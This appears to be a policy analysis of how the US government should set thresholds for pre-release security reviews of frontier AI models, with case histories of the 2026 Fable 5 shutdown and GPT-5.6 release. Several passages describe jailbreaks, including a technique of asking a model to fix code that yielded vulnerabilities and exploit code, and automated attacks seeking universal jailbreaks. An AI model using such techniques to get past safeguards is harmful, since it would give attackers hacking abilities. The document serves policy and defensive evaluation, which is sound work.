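If the team gives full reviews to A, B and C, the expected loss avoided is 150 + 80 + 30, or $260 million. If it divides its time equally among the five models, each gets 2.4 weeks, which is 60 per cent of a full review. Assuming that the chance of finding something rises in proportion to the time spent, the five shorter reviews would avoid 60 per cent of $272 million, or about $163 million, which is almost $100 million less than full reviews of A, B and C.

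Assuming that findings are proportional to review time helps the case for concentration, because testers may find the most obvious problems in the first week. But D and E add so little that the equal split would catch up only if a 2.4-week review found about 96 per cent of what a four-week review finds. If short reviews mostly repeat the developer's own work, and new discoveries come in the last week or two, the equal split does even worse than $163 million.

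A fixed threshold could prevent this concentration if every covered model had to get the same review. Suppose officials had set the threshold in the example when E was state-of-the-art. All five models would now qualify, so the team would have to split its time equally among them. But the order doesn't guarantee equal reviews. It allows access for "up to 30 days", so officials could keep a stable threshold and still spend four weeks on A and two days on E. Much of the benefit of concentration comes from being free to vary the depth of a review, which the government can do without moving the threshold.

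### What would overturn the result

Model A is worth about nineteen times as much per week as D, so the guesses would have to be badly wrong to reverse their order. C is worth less than four times as much as D, so a smaller error could change which of those two ranks higher. The argument is therefore strong for the one or two leading models but much weaker for deciding where the list should end.

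Some developers do little testing of their own, which leaves more for the government to find. If that raised D's p from 0.04 to above 0.15, reviewing D would be worth more than reviewing C. A model trained specially for biology or hacking could also have a higher p, because it would be more dangerous than its general ability suggests.

The carry-over between models can also work against concentration. Suppose A and B have nearly the same abilities. Once the team has reviewed A, it knows most of what a review of B would reveal, so B's p might fall from 0.20 to 0.02. A full review of B would then be worth $2 million a week, no more than a review of D. Anthropic and OpenAI did not say whether they had found the same cryptographic weaknesses. If they had, a government team might have learned nearly as much by examining one company's model closely and spending the rest of its time on something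 quite different.

**A change in *a*.** A discovery has value only if it leads someone to do something they wouldn't have done anyway. In September OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get its most powerful cyber abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Test results can therefore change a release. But OpenAI based the limit on its own threshold, and a government team that only confirmed the result would have added little. In the example, C drops behind D if C's *a* falls below about 0.13 while D's stays at 0.5.

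There is some evidence that the government's own reviews change releases. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that it asked companies to pause their work on breaking encryption. He names no sources for either claim. Two days later, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA disputed the account of a pause. If the first claim is true, a may be fairly high for the models the NSA examines, even though the framework is voluntary on paper.

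Reducing c, the time a test takes, raises the value of testing weaker models most. If a one-week review of D found as much as a four-week one, it would be worth $8 million a week, slightly more than a review of C. A standard automated test could be worth even more. Suppose one takes half a day, or a tenth of a working week, and has a 1 per cent chance of finding something new in D. Its expected value is $2 million, or $20 million a week, the same as a full review of B. A team that cared only about the value of its time would run that test before starting its full review of C. The formula therefore supports concentrating long reviews on the most capable models, but it doesn't support leaving weaker models untested.

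L is the hardest quantity to estimate, because a serious attack on a bank or a power grid could cost far more than any figure in the table. This probably strengthens the case for concentration. If the worst losses come from abilities that defenders have never seen, and the strongest models show those abilities first, then L is even larger for A and B. But a model that anyone can download cannot be withdrawn, so finding a danger before its release might prevent more loss than finding the same danger in a closed model.

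### The NSA's wish for "all the models"

NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba told an intelligence conference in Bethesda, Maryland, on 27 August, "We want access to all the models." This seems to contradict the case for concentrating on the most capable models, since an agency that favored a short list would presumably want access to fewer.

Separating access for use from access for testing removes most of the difficulty. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* points out that "access" could mean the NSA using a model through the developer's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or receiving a model to test the security of classified networks. A national security directive in June required defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff without delay. It also encouraged them to buy from several suppliers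 to avoid depending on one company.

The NSA has practical reasons to want access to several models. Current and former officials told the New York Times that the agency has been using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Parts of the agency then temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the administration's export-control dispute with Anthropic. Analysts with other models available could have kept working.

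The two kinds of access also take different amounts of testers' time. Once the agency has a contract and a secure connection, giving analysts another model to use takes little of that time, while another full review takes weeks. The NSA can therefore sensibly want to use every model but closely examine only a few. Kosiba did not say which kind of access he meant. Even if he meant both, the agency could give most of the models only standard tests.

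Broad access also creates a security risk, because the government has to protect every unreleased model it holds. The Foundation for American Innovation cites reports that unauthorised users had already reached Mythos through an outside vendor's systems. It wants the first government users to be small, vetted teams in agencies such as CISA, the NSA and the FBI. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said in May that it would be "insane" for the spy agencies not to have early access to models that could be used for hacking and defence. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* reported that he also wanted the Commerce Department involved.

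Himes did not explain why, but there is a good reason to involve a second agency. The NSA both defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones. When its testers find that a model can exploit an unknown flaw, telling the software's maker protects everyone who uses the software, including the foreign governments the NSA spies on. If the agency sometimes keeps such flaws for its own operations, those findings don't lead to patches, and a is lower than the framework's supporters hope.

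## The developers' case for thresholds known in advance

A threshold that rises with the frontier lets testers spend their time on the strongest models. But it also leaves developers unsure whether a model will be covered when they plan its release, because they make most of those plans months before anyone can test the finished model. In August, Axios reported that companies wanted to know early whether the models they were developing were likely to fall under the framework.

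The companies have mostly asked publicly for a dependable process, without naming a numerical threshold. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, written about two weeks before the framework was due, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), said, "We need a consistent and repeatable approach." He thought that "an undefined federal process" was no more likely than a patchwork of state laws to produce a coherent safety regime. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute sets out a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

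The most precise version of this demand comes from outside the companies. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes that a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will want to review the model. De Mooy, a consultant on AI governance, finds pre-release review reasonable in principle and accepts that some technical details should stay classified. But she wants the government to say publicly which kinds of capability count, what standard of evidence it applies and how the NSA's director reaches a decision.

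The August framework leaves its main terms undefined, so it doesn't seem to give developers a clear threshold in advance. The law firm Ropes & Gray had warned in June that classified criteria might prevent developers from knowing beforehand whether a model met the threshold.

### What a developer decides before the model is finished

The high-security environment that the August framework calls for probably takes the longest to arrange. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, interprets the framework's limits on employee access as applying to the company's own staff. If that is right, a developer has to finish any work that needs the model before the 30 days begin, or go without the model for a month.

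The company also has to decide which tests to build. A team that expects a review of hacking ability will want its own hacking tests ready when training ends, so that it knows roughly what the government will find. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a note by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues for clients of the law firm Skadden, advises developers to start such assessments early. It also advises working out which employees will deal with the classified evaluations and whether they have security clearances.

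Safeguards require computing power as well as staff. Before OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in June, it spent several weeks attacking its own protections. It used automated attacks to look for universal jailbreaks, tricks that get past a model's refusals in many different situations. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), these attacks alone used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, or about 29 days on a thousand of them. A company that hasn't set chips aside for this work must take them from another project.

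Some safeguards also change what a company can promise its customers. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and it acknowledged that this hurt its relations with them. A developer that learns late that it needs a similar measure may have to reopen signed contracts. Business partners also plan around launch dates. When OpenAI announced the limited preview of GPT-5.6, it said the strongest version would run on hardware from the chipmaker Cerebras in July. TechTarget advises companies that buy AI models to allow for review delays in their own plans.

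### One release, planned twice

Suppose a company trains a model from 4 January to 30 April 2027. A review would require a secure environment, which takes eight weeks to set up, and a set of hacking tests, which takes six weeks to build. The finished model needs four weeks of ordinary safeguard work. If it is good at hacking, it also needs two more weeks of work on hacking safeguards, and the team needs the tests to do that work. The government then has the model for the full 30 days, followed by trusted partners for four weeks, and then everyone else gets it. These durations are invented but meant to be plausible.

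In the first version, the company knows the threshold in January and expects its model to cross it. In the second, it expects no review and promises customers the model on 28 June. When training ends, it asks the government to confirm this, and on 17 May it learns that the model is covered. It can then do all the work and release late, or do less of it to stay close to the promised date.

| Step | Threshold known in January | Told on 17 May, keeps the work | Told on 17 May, keeps the date |
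|---|---|---|---|
| Secure environment | Ready before training ends | 17 May to 12 July | Improvised in two weeks |
| Hacking tests | Ready before training ends | 17 May to 28 June | Not built |
| Ordinary safeguards | 3 to 31 May | 3 to 31 May | 3 to 31 May |
| Hacking safeguards | 31 May to 14 June | 28 June to 12 July | None |
| Government's 30 days | 14 June to 14 July | 12 July to 11 August | 31 May to 30 June |
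| Trusted partners | 14 July to 11 August | 11 August to 8 September | None |
| General release | 11 August | 8 September | 30 June |
| Date promised to customers | 11 August | 28 June | 28 June |

A company that keeps all the work releases the model four weeks later than it would have with notice, and more than ten weeks after the date it promised. The outcome in the last column should worry the government more. In that case, the company releases the model only two days late, but without hacking safeguards, and hospitals and banks lose the four-week head start that the order was partly meant to give them. The team also can't easily catch up in June if its own access to the model is limited during the review.

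The delay depends on how well prepared the company was. If it already had the secure environment and the tests, it could start on the hacking safeguards on 31 May, hand the model over on 14 June and release it on 11 August, as if it had known in January. Only the promise to customers would be wrong. Leading developers ought to be in roughly this position, because they use their strongest models internally, often long before release. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, a collection of comments from researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien wants the NSA to consider models that companies never intend to release. A company with such a model on its servers needs good security and hacking tests whatever the government's threshold is.

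Advance notice is therefore worth most to a company that is unsure whether it will be covered. Suppose that preparing for a review costs $5 million, and that a review the company has not prepared for costs $40 million in total. A company that cannot find out whether it will be reviewed should prepare if it puts the chance above one in eight. At one in eight, it expects to lose $5 million whether it prepares or not. If it could find out, it would prepare only when necessary and spend about $0.6 million on average. For a company that is 95 per cent sure of a review, finding out saves only $250,000. Notice is therefore likely to help Meta more than Anthropic, which can be surer of a review.

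Announcing thresholds in advance also helps the government. Companies whose models are near an unclear threshold may submit them just to be safe. Two or three such submissions a quarter would use up a good part of CAISI's capacity for full reviews, unless officials screened them first.

Advance notice could even give testers more time. Theo Bearman, one of the researchers quoted by Rosen and O'Brien, says that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them, and that longer access would help. If the company in the example had known in January about a 60-day review, it could have released the model on 10 September, two days later than after a surprise 30-day review. A developer might well accept the longer review in exchange for certainty.

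### The companies' own thresholds

The leading developers already plan around capability thresholds they wrote themselves. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for each type of risk. A model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and while it is developing a Critical one.

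Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses AI Safety Levels, which are sets of security and deployment measures that become stricter as models become more capable. In the 2025 versions of the policy, the formal capability thresholds covered weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research. The company had committed only to investigating models' hacking ability. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has "Critical Capability Levels", some of them for cyber attacks, and the company runs tests intended to give a warning before a model reaches one. Developers have no such warning under the August framework. All three companies revise these documents, so the details may have changed.

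GPT-5.6 shows how a company's judgement and the government's can differ. OpenAI tested the strongest version, Sol, on the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself, so OpenAI placed it below the Critical threshold for hacking. Officials still asked for a limited release, although the government had not yet finished a threshold of its own to compare with OpenAI's. OpenAI partly agreed with the officials. It said one reason for a phased release was that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model.

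If the government's threshold is lower than the company's, the company may have to prepare for a review of a model it considered fairly ordinary. If the government's is higher, the company could keep applying its own stricter rules, but it would be under pressure to relax them once a competitor pointed out that its model was below the government's threshold. The two thresholds may also measure different things. Because the order's definition covers only hacking, a model's biological abilities could trigger a developer's strictest safeguards without making it a covered model. The government doesn't need to adopt the companies' thresholds, but companies need to know its threshold well enough to check a model against both with one set of tests.

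### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

On 2 June, the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI published its own plan for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The plan accepts much of the case for concentrating on the strongest systems. Once CAISI has the staff and expertise, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release, a requirement "narrowly targeted" at those models. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not stop a release. The developer would publish the findings along with its response.

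OpenAI wants precision mainly on timing and on updates. It wants the law to set a deadline for each evaluation and to let the developer release the model without penalty if CAISI misses it. It also wants "clear thresholds" for when a later version of a model needs a new evaluation. For a company that expects its main models to be covered anyway, these may matter more than the original threshold. GPT-5.6 came in three sizes, and developers often improve a model after its release. A company that updated its model every two months and waited 30 days each time would spend about half the year in review.

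But OpenAI did not propose a threshold. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an Institute for Security and Technology markup of the plan, points out that the plan's effect on start-ups depends on where the threshold is set and who pays for compliance.

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), published eight days later, was more specific. It would cover developers whose models take more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, if the company also earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company knows all of this before training starts, so the proposal passes De Mooy's test. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic adds that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train. It also wants the agency to hold equally capable models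 to the same standards, and developers who think it hasn't to be able to challenge it quickly in court.

### Would companies use a clear line to avoid review?

A company that knows where a threshold is can stay just below it. De Mooy concedes that a developer can keep its training under a compute threshold, or add abilities afterwards with methods that use little computing. With a capability threshold, a developer could ask for a ruling before finishing the training that improves the model's hacking.

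If a company stays below the threshold by making its model worse at hacking, the government gets much of what it wanted without using any testers' time. If the company only rearranges the training, the danger remains and nobody examines it. A rule that brings a model back for review after a significant improvement would deal with most avoidance of this second kind, and OpenAI's request for thresholds on updates could serve that purpose. The leading companies also have limited room to hold back, because they sell their models as the best available.

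The suspicion that companies want the threshold set high is better supported. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the August framework, and the public cannot see what they asked for. Khan worries less about the law itself than about the measurements it would rely on. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop some of the most important ones with developers, using data the developers supply. She argues that a neutral law based on such benchmarks would in effect be an industry regime.

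She also objects to the missed-deadline rule, under which the review would bind companies least when CAISI was most overloaded. If seven models arrived in a quarter in which CAISI could review only five, two would be released before their evaluations were finished. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead. Developers could still plan, because they would know the latest possible date.

Anthropic's proposal is some evidence that a company can want a clear threshold without wanting a high one. Its compute threshold is the same as the one in the European Union's AI Act and a tenth of the one in Biden's 2023 order. However, the proposal's financial conditions exempt smaller companies, and a low threshold puts Anthropic at little disadvantage when its main competitors are also above it.

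### Does a voluntary scheme need a precise line?

It is less clear why the government owes companies precise thresholds if they are free to ignore the framework. A White House official told Axios in July that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies" and that they did not need permission. On this view, a developer worried about delaying a launch can decline the review.

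The more a company stands to lose by refusing a voluntary review, the stronger its claim to know the terms. Few people outside the government seem to believe that companies can refuse without consequences. Levi and colleagues warn that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, and Ropes & Gray expect that wide participation could turn a voluntary scheme into the standard of care by which others judge a company. After the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June, the law firm HSF Kramer wrote in *License to model* (2026) that the real question for the industry is how voluntary the review is.

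The voluntary form also makes thresholds less dependable for developers, because under section 5 of the order nobody can enforce any of it against the government in court. Officials could publish an exact threshold in January and change it in May, and the company in the example would have no remedy. This may be why both OpenAI and Anthropic ask for a statute. Khan notes that an agency revising binding rules normally has to give notice, invite comments and explain its reasons, which slows it down but lets companies plan. Part of the flexibility that the National Cyber Director praised in August comes from not having to take those steps.

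### Asking for a ruling

The order already lets developers ask for a ruling on a model under development. If the answer were confidential, the company would learn what it needs to know without revealing the threshold to anyone else. This is the best reply to the demand for a published threshold. In the example, the company must start work on the secure environment and the hacking tests by 19 April, eleven days before training ends, to keep its August release date. It doesn't need to know the threshold in January, as long as it gets a reliable answer by the middle of April and has not yet promised customers a date. De Mooy's deadline, the end of the training run, is therefore about right.

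As written, the order doesn't guarantee such an answer, because it sets no deadline for a reply and doesn't commit the government to stand by one. The advice to submit models close to release, which Axios reported in August, also makes an early reply less likely. Developers can infer little from a ruling on one model about how the next will be treated, particularly if the threshold changes in between. Officials could fix much of this by promising a provisional answer within a set period, such as two weeks, and by saying how long it would hold.

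An early answer about whether a model needs testing would still be partly a guess, because the later stages of training can add a lot to a model's hacking ability and the developer may not know how capable the final version will be. Publishing the threshold would remove that uncertainty only if the threshold were based on something a company can calculate in advance, such as training compute.

Even a company that knows it will face a review does not know what will follow. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that nobody, including the administration, knew which safety standards would make officials comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos. By then, OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for a month. It thought it might have to stagger the release, but according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6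 model under restrictions* (2026), it did not anticipate that the government would approve each customer and limit the launch to about 20 partners.

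## What happened in summer 2026, when the criteria were unclear

In June 2026 the government twice restricted leading American models before it had finished its rules for reviewing them. First the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and then the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who said the country had had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, "with no consistent rules". Most of the harm had causes other than unclear thresholds, though both cases seem to support the developers' demand for clear ones.

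### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing. The US government and Britain's AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic told the government the launch date several times and officials did not object. Anthropic claimed to have had explicit approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

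Trust between Anthropic and the government was already low. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a quarrel over who could use Mythos. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company at the government's request. According to the Washington Post, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

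Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak in Fable. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June in a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 pm, according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", without further details. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm. Anthropic would need a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about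 10 pm it had cut off all users.

The government had serious reasons to worry. Anthropic had called Mythos-class models too dangerous for general release, and Fable was a Mythos-class model with safeguards. Anyone who bypassed them might gain access to the abilities that Anthropic was withholding. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks wrote that a highly credible partner of both sides had found a bypass. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls when he refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* also relayed reports that a Chinese group had accessed the model.

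Officials also objected to Anthropic's attitude. One said the company knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway: "They came to every fork in the road and took the wrong fork." A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic could have avoided the dispute by moving to fix the problem or pausing access. Wrongly leaving the model available would also have been a worse mistake than shutting it down unnecessarily, because the government could reverse a shutdown but nobody could undo a successful attack on a bank.

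Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Fable found several vulnerabilities this way and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later gave the same work to weaker models. Three of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it tried could write the same demonstration, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

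Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, but anyone with access to Amazon's report could check it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities, but they do not seem to have said publicly which ones. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that he said the department does such assessments at CAISI. The government's evaluation does not appear to be public.

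### How the controls ended

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by 14 June, but by 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. Lutnick made the first concession on 26 June, in a letter that said discussions had "yielded significant progress" and allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases for both models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department extends export controls to advanced AI models* (2026) explains that the letter also let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again but left the controls on Fable in place.

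Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", the chance that the models would reach the wrong users. Fable returned on 1 July, nineteen days after it became unavailable. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often than before.

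The new classifier gives some support to both sides. Anthropic fixed the problem in under three weeks, which supports Sacks's view that a fix was possible, but it plainly could not have done so in 90 minutes. Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, it is hard to see why Fable had to be taken offline the same afternoon.

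Customers and Anthropic lost the most. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, and the company lost sales from it while preparing to list its shares. Glasswing partners were supposed to get a head start in fixing their software, but they lost access to their best tool, Mythos 5, for at least two weeks. The government gained more help for its testers. Anthropic promised earlier access to models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government evaluators, and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research.

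### The export-control power

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter rather than Executive Order 14409. Such a letter is a private notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular export. Kessler said that, unlike licence applications, these letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts the letter's legal basis. Lutnick cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia and China, yet the letter covered all foreign nationals. It also treated a foreigner's use of Fable inside the United States as an export. The regulations allow that treatment when a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner, but someone who uses Fable over the internet sees only its answers, not its parameters. The department could reply that a rival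 might collect enough answers to train a copy of the model. The essay questions this argument because the same regulations exclude software that a skilled engineer could reverse-engineer with great effort.

The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended. Members of Congress also complained. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, objected to the government making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler was unapologetic and said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's pathway for sharing models.

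### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release of GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic lost its models. On 24 June Lutnick discussed the release with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Two White House offices, those of the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, asked OpenAI to give the model at first only to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

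Nobody had reported a jailbreak this time. A source said the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that it wanted to be sure OpenAI had adequate safeguards for a model that powerful. This fits what an official had told Axios after the Fable shutdown, that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. So there was a rough threshold by mid-June, although OpenAI had to learn of it from officials or the news.

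The White House used no legal power, and OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary. But Lutnick had signed the letter to Anthropic less than two weeks before he spoke to Altman, so OpenAI could easily imagine what might happen if it refused. When the limited preview began on 26 June, OpenAI proposed customers and the government gave feedback on them. According to teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6 as US seeks early access*, Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

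CAISI did more testing during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, and OpenAI released all three versions of the model two days later. A White House official denied any such approval.

The wait lasted thirteen days and did much less harm than the Fable shutdown, because OpenAI did not have to take anything away from existing users. But it kept the model from most of the security teams that might have used it for defence. OpenAI also made use of the time, since it had planned for human testers to spend two more weeks attacking its safeguards before the full launch. It is unclear how much sooner the company would have released GPT-5.6 without the wait.

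### What caused the harm

The table separates the main harms by cause.

| Harm | Main cause | Would a published threshold have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw models that officials had let it launch | No agreed procedure after release | No |
| American customers lost Fable because of a rule about foreigners | Use of export controls | No |
| Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 | Use of export controls, and probably the quarrel over the partner list | No |
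| Anthropic and officials could not agree how serious the jailbreak was | Dispute over safeguards | No |
| OpenAI did not expect officials to approve each customer | No agreed procedure before release | No |
| The two cheaper versions of GPT-5.6 waited along with the strongest | Unclear threshold, at least in part | Perhaps |

The second row is the clearest. If the government had asked Anthropic to switch off Fable's help with cybersecurity for two weeks, most customers would hardly have noticed. This was probably feasible, because Anthropic could already send blocked requests to an older model. Export controls apply to who receives a technology, so the Commerce Department could not easily use them to restrict only one ability.

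The third row is partly an inference. Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but that hardly matters for Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and goes only to selected partners. Officials may have included Mythos 5 because it shares an underlying model with Fable. But the dispute over the extra 50 organisations gave them another reason, and the later exemption for named partners suggests that they were partly concerned about which partners were on the list.

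### Would a published threshold have helped?

Suppose the government had announced on 2 June that it wanted to review every model at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April model. By Anthropic's account, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have met that threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 versions, would have met it or come very close, since OpenAI found it competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. A much higher threshold would have missed the models that worried officials most, so any plausible threshold would have covered Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Sol.

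The answer would have changed little for Fable. Anthropic already knew that the government was interested, and government testers had already examined the safeguards. A full 30-day review might have found Amazon's technique before the launch. But testers inside and outside the government had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, and they could well have considered a narrow jailbreak like Amazon's unimportant. Anthropic had said at the launch that some jailbreaks were likely.

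Anthropic and the officials had no threshold for how bad a jailbreak must be before the government acts. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft would score each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's technique would probably score low on the first two, but high on the last two because asking a model to fix some code takes almost no skill. This mix may be why each side found the other unreasonable. Anthropic has the better argument if weaker models could do everything that Fable did, since an easy way to get an ability that is already widely available adds little danger.

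With GPT-5.6, the missing piece was mostly a timetable. OpenAI's month of previews to the government, followed by the limited release, closely resembled the steps in the order. If OpenAI had known these steps and their length beforehand, it could have promised customers the model on 9 July and perhaps lost no time at all. (The previews included meetings as well as tests, so they may have been less thorough than the review in the order.)

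The cheaper versions, Terra and Luna, are the best example of harm from an unclear threshold. OpenAI described Terra, the middle version, as about as capable as GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, and Luna was cheaper still. If there had been a public threshold at the level of Mythos, OpenAI might have been able to release both on 26 June and hold back only Sol, though it might have preferred to launch all three together.

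Even this case depends on where the threshold was. Axios had reported in the spring that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos, yet in June an official said that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Officials may have used a different test, or matching Mythos may not have been enough. Companies with models this close to the threshold would have benefited considerably from knowing which explanation was right.

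A public threshold would also have made it easier to check whether the government treated companies alike. OpenAI cooperated early and waited thirteen days, while Anthropic resisted and lost its models for nineteen days. Before June, the administration had already fought Anthropic over military uses of its models, and Sacks had accused it of "fear-mongering" to win favourable regulation. But Anthropic's model was the only one with a reported jailbreak, and it was already in public use. The two cases differ in so many ways that outsiders cannot tell how much the bad relations affected Anthropic's treatment.

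### Reviews since August

No similar public dispute seems to have occurred after the August framework was completed. The best-documented case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 2 September, in an interview with Commerce Secretary Lutnick at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, Altman called the government's voluntary review of Astra a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He was unlikely to complain on stage with Lutnick, but this was still much warmer than his comments in June.

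OpenAI released Astra to selected organisations the next day and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had earlier slowed the release on its own initiative to do more safety testing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) summarises that work and describes stronger protections against jailbreaks and theft, but does not mention the government's review. Outsiders therefore don't know what officials found, how long they took, or whether they asked for changes.

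Astra was more capable than GPT-5.6, yet it seems to have been released with less trouble while the threshold was still secret. This is some evidence that a settled procedure can help a company even if the threshold is secret. OpenAI could also have done better simply because it had been through the process once before.

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public on 1 September but limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations, according to tbreak. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026) noted that Mythos 5 had been under a similar limit in July, after the export controls ended. It is unclear whether Anthropic or the government wanted the limit on Mythos 5.1. There appears to be no public account of how officials handled Anthropic's Fable 5.2 or Google's Gemini 4 later in the autumn.

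The absence of public disputes may not mean that reviews go smoothly. If VandeHei is right that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, companies and officials must have settled some serious disagreements in private. Astra also came from a company that could be almost certain of a review, and nothing public shows how the framework has worked for a developer like Meta, which cannot be as sure that its models will be reviewed.

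## Ways to draw the line: training compute, measured capability and rank

Whether one threshold can serve both developers and testers depends on what it measures. Developers need to know before a training run ends whether their model will qualify for testing, and testers need a rule that limits their work to the few models worth a month of their time. The threshold should also stay meaningful for at least a year and be easy enough to apply to every model that might qualify. Most existing laws use training compute. Executive Order 14409 uses a classified test of hacking ability, and the August framework adds how a model ranks against its rivals. In November 2026, OpenAI suggested a measure called perplexity.

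### Training compute

For a standard language model, a developer can estimate training compute with one multiplication:

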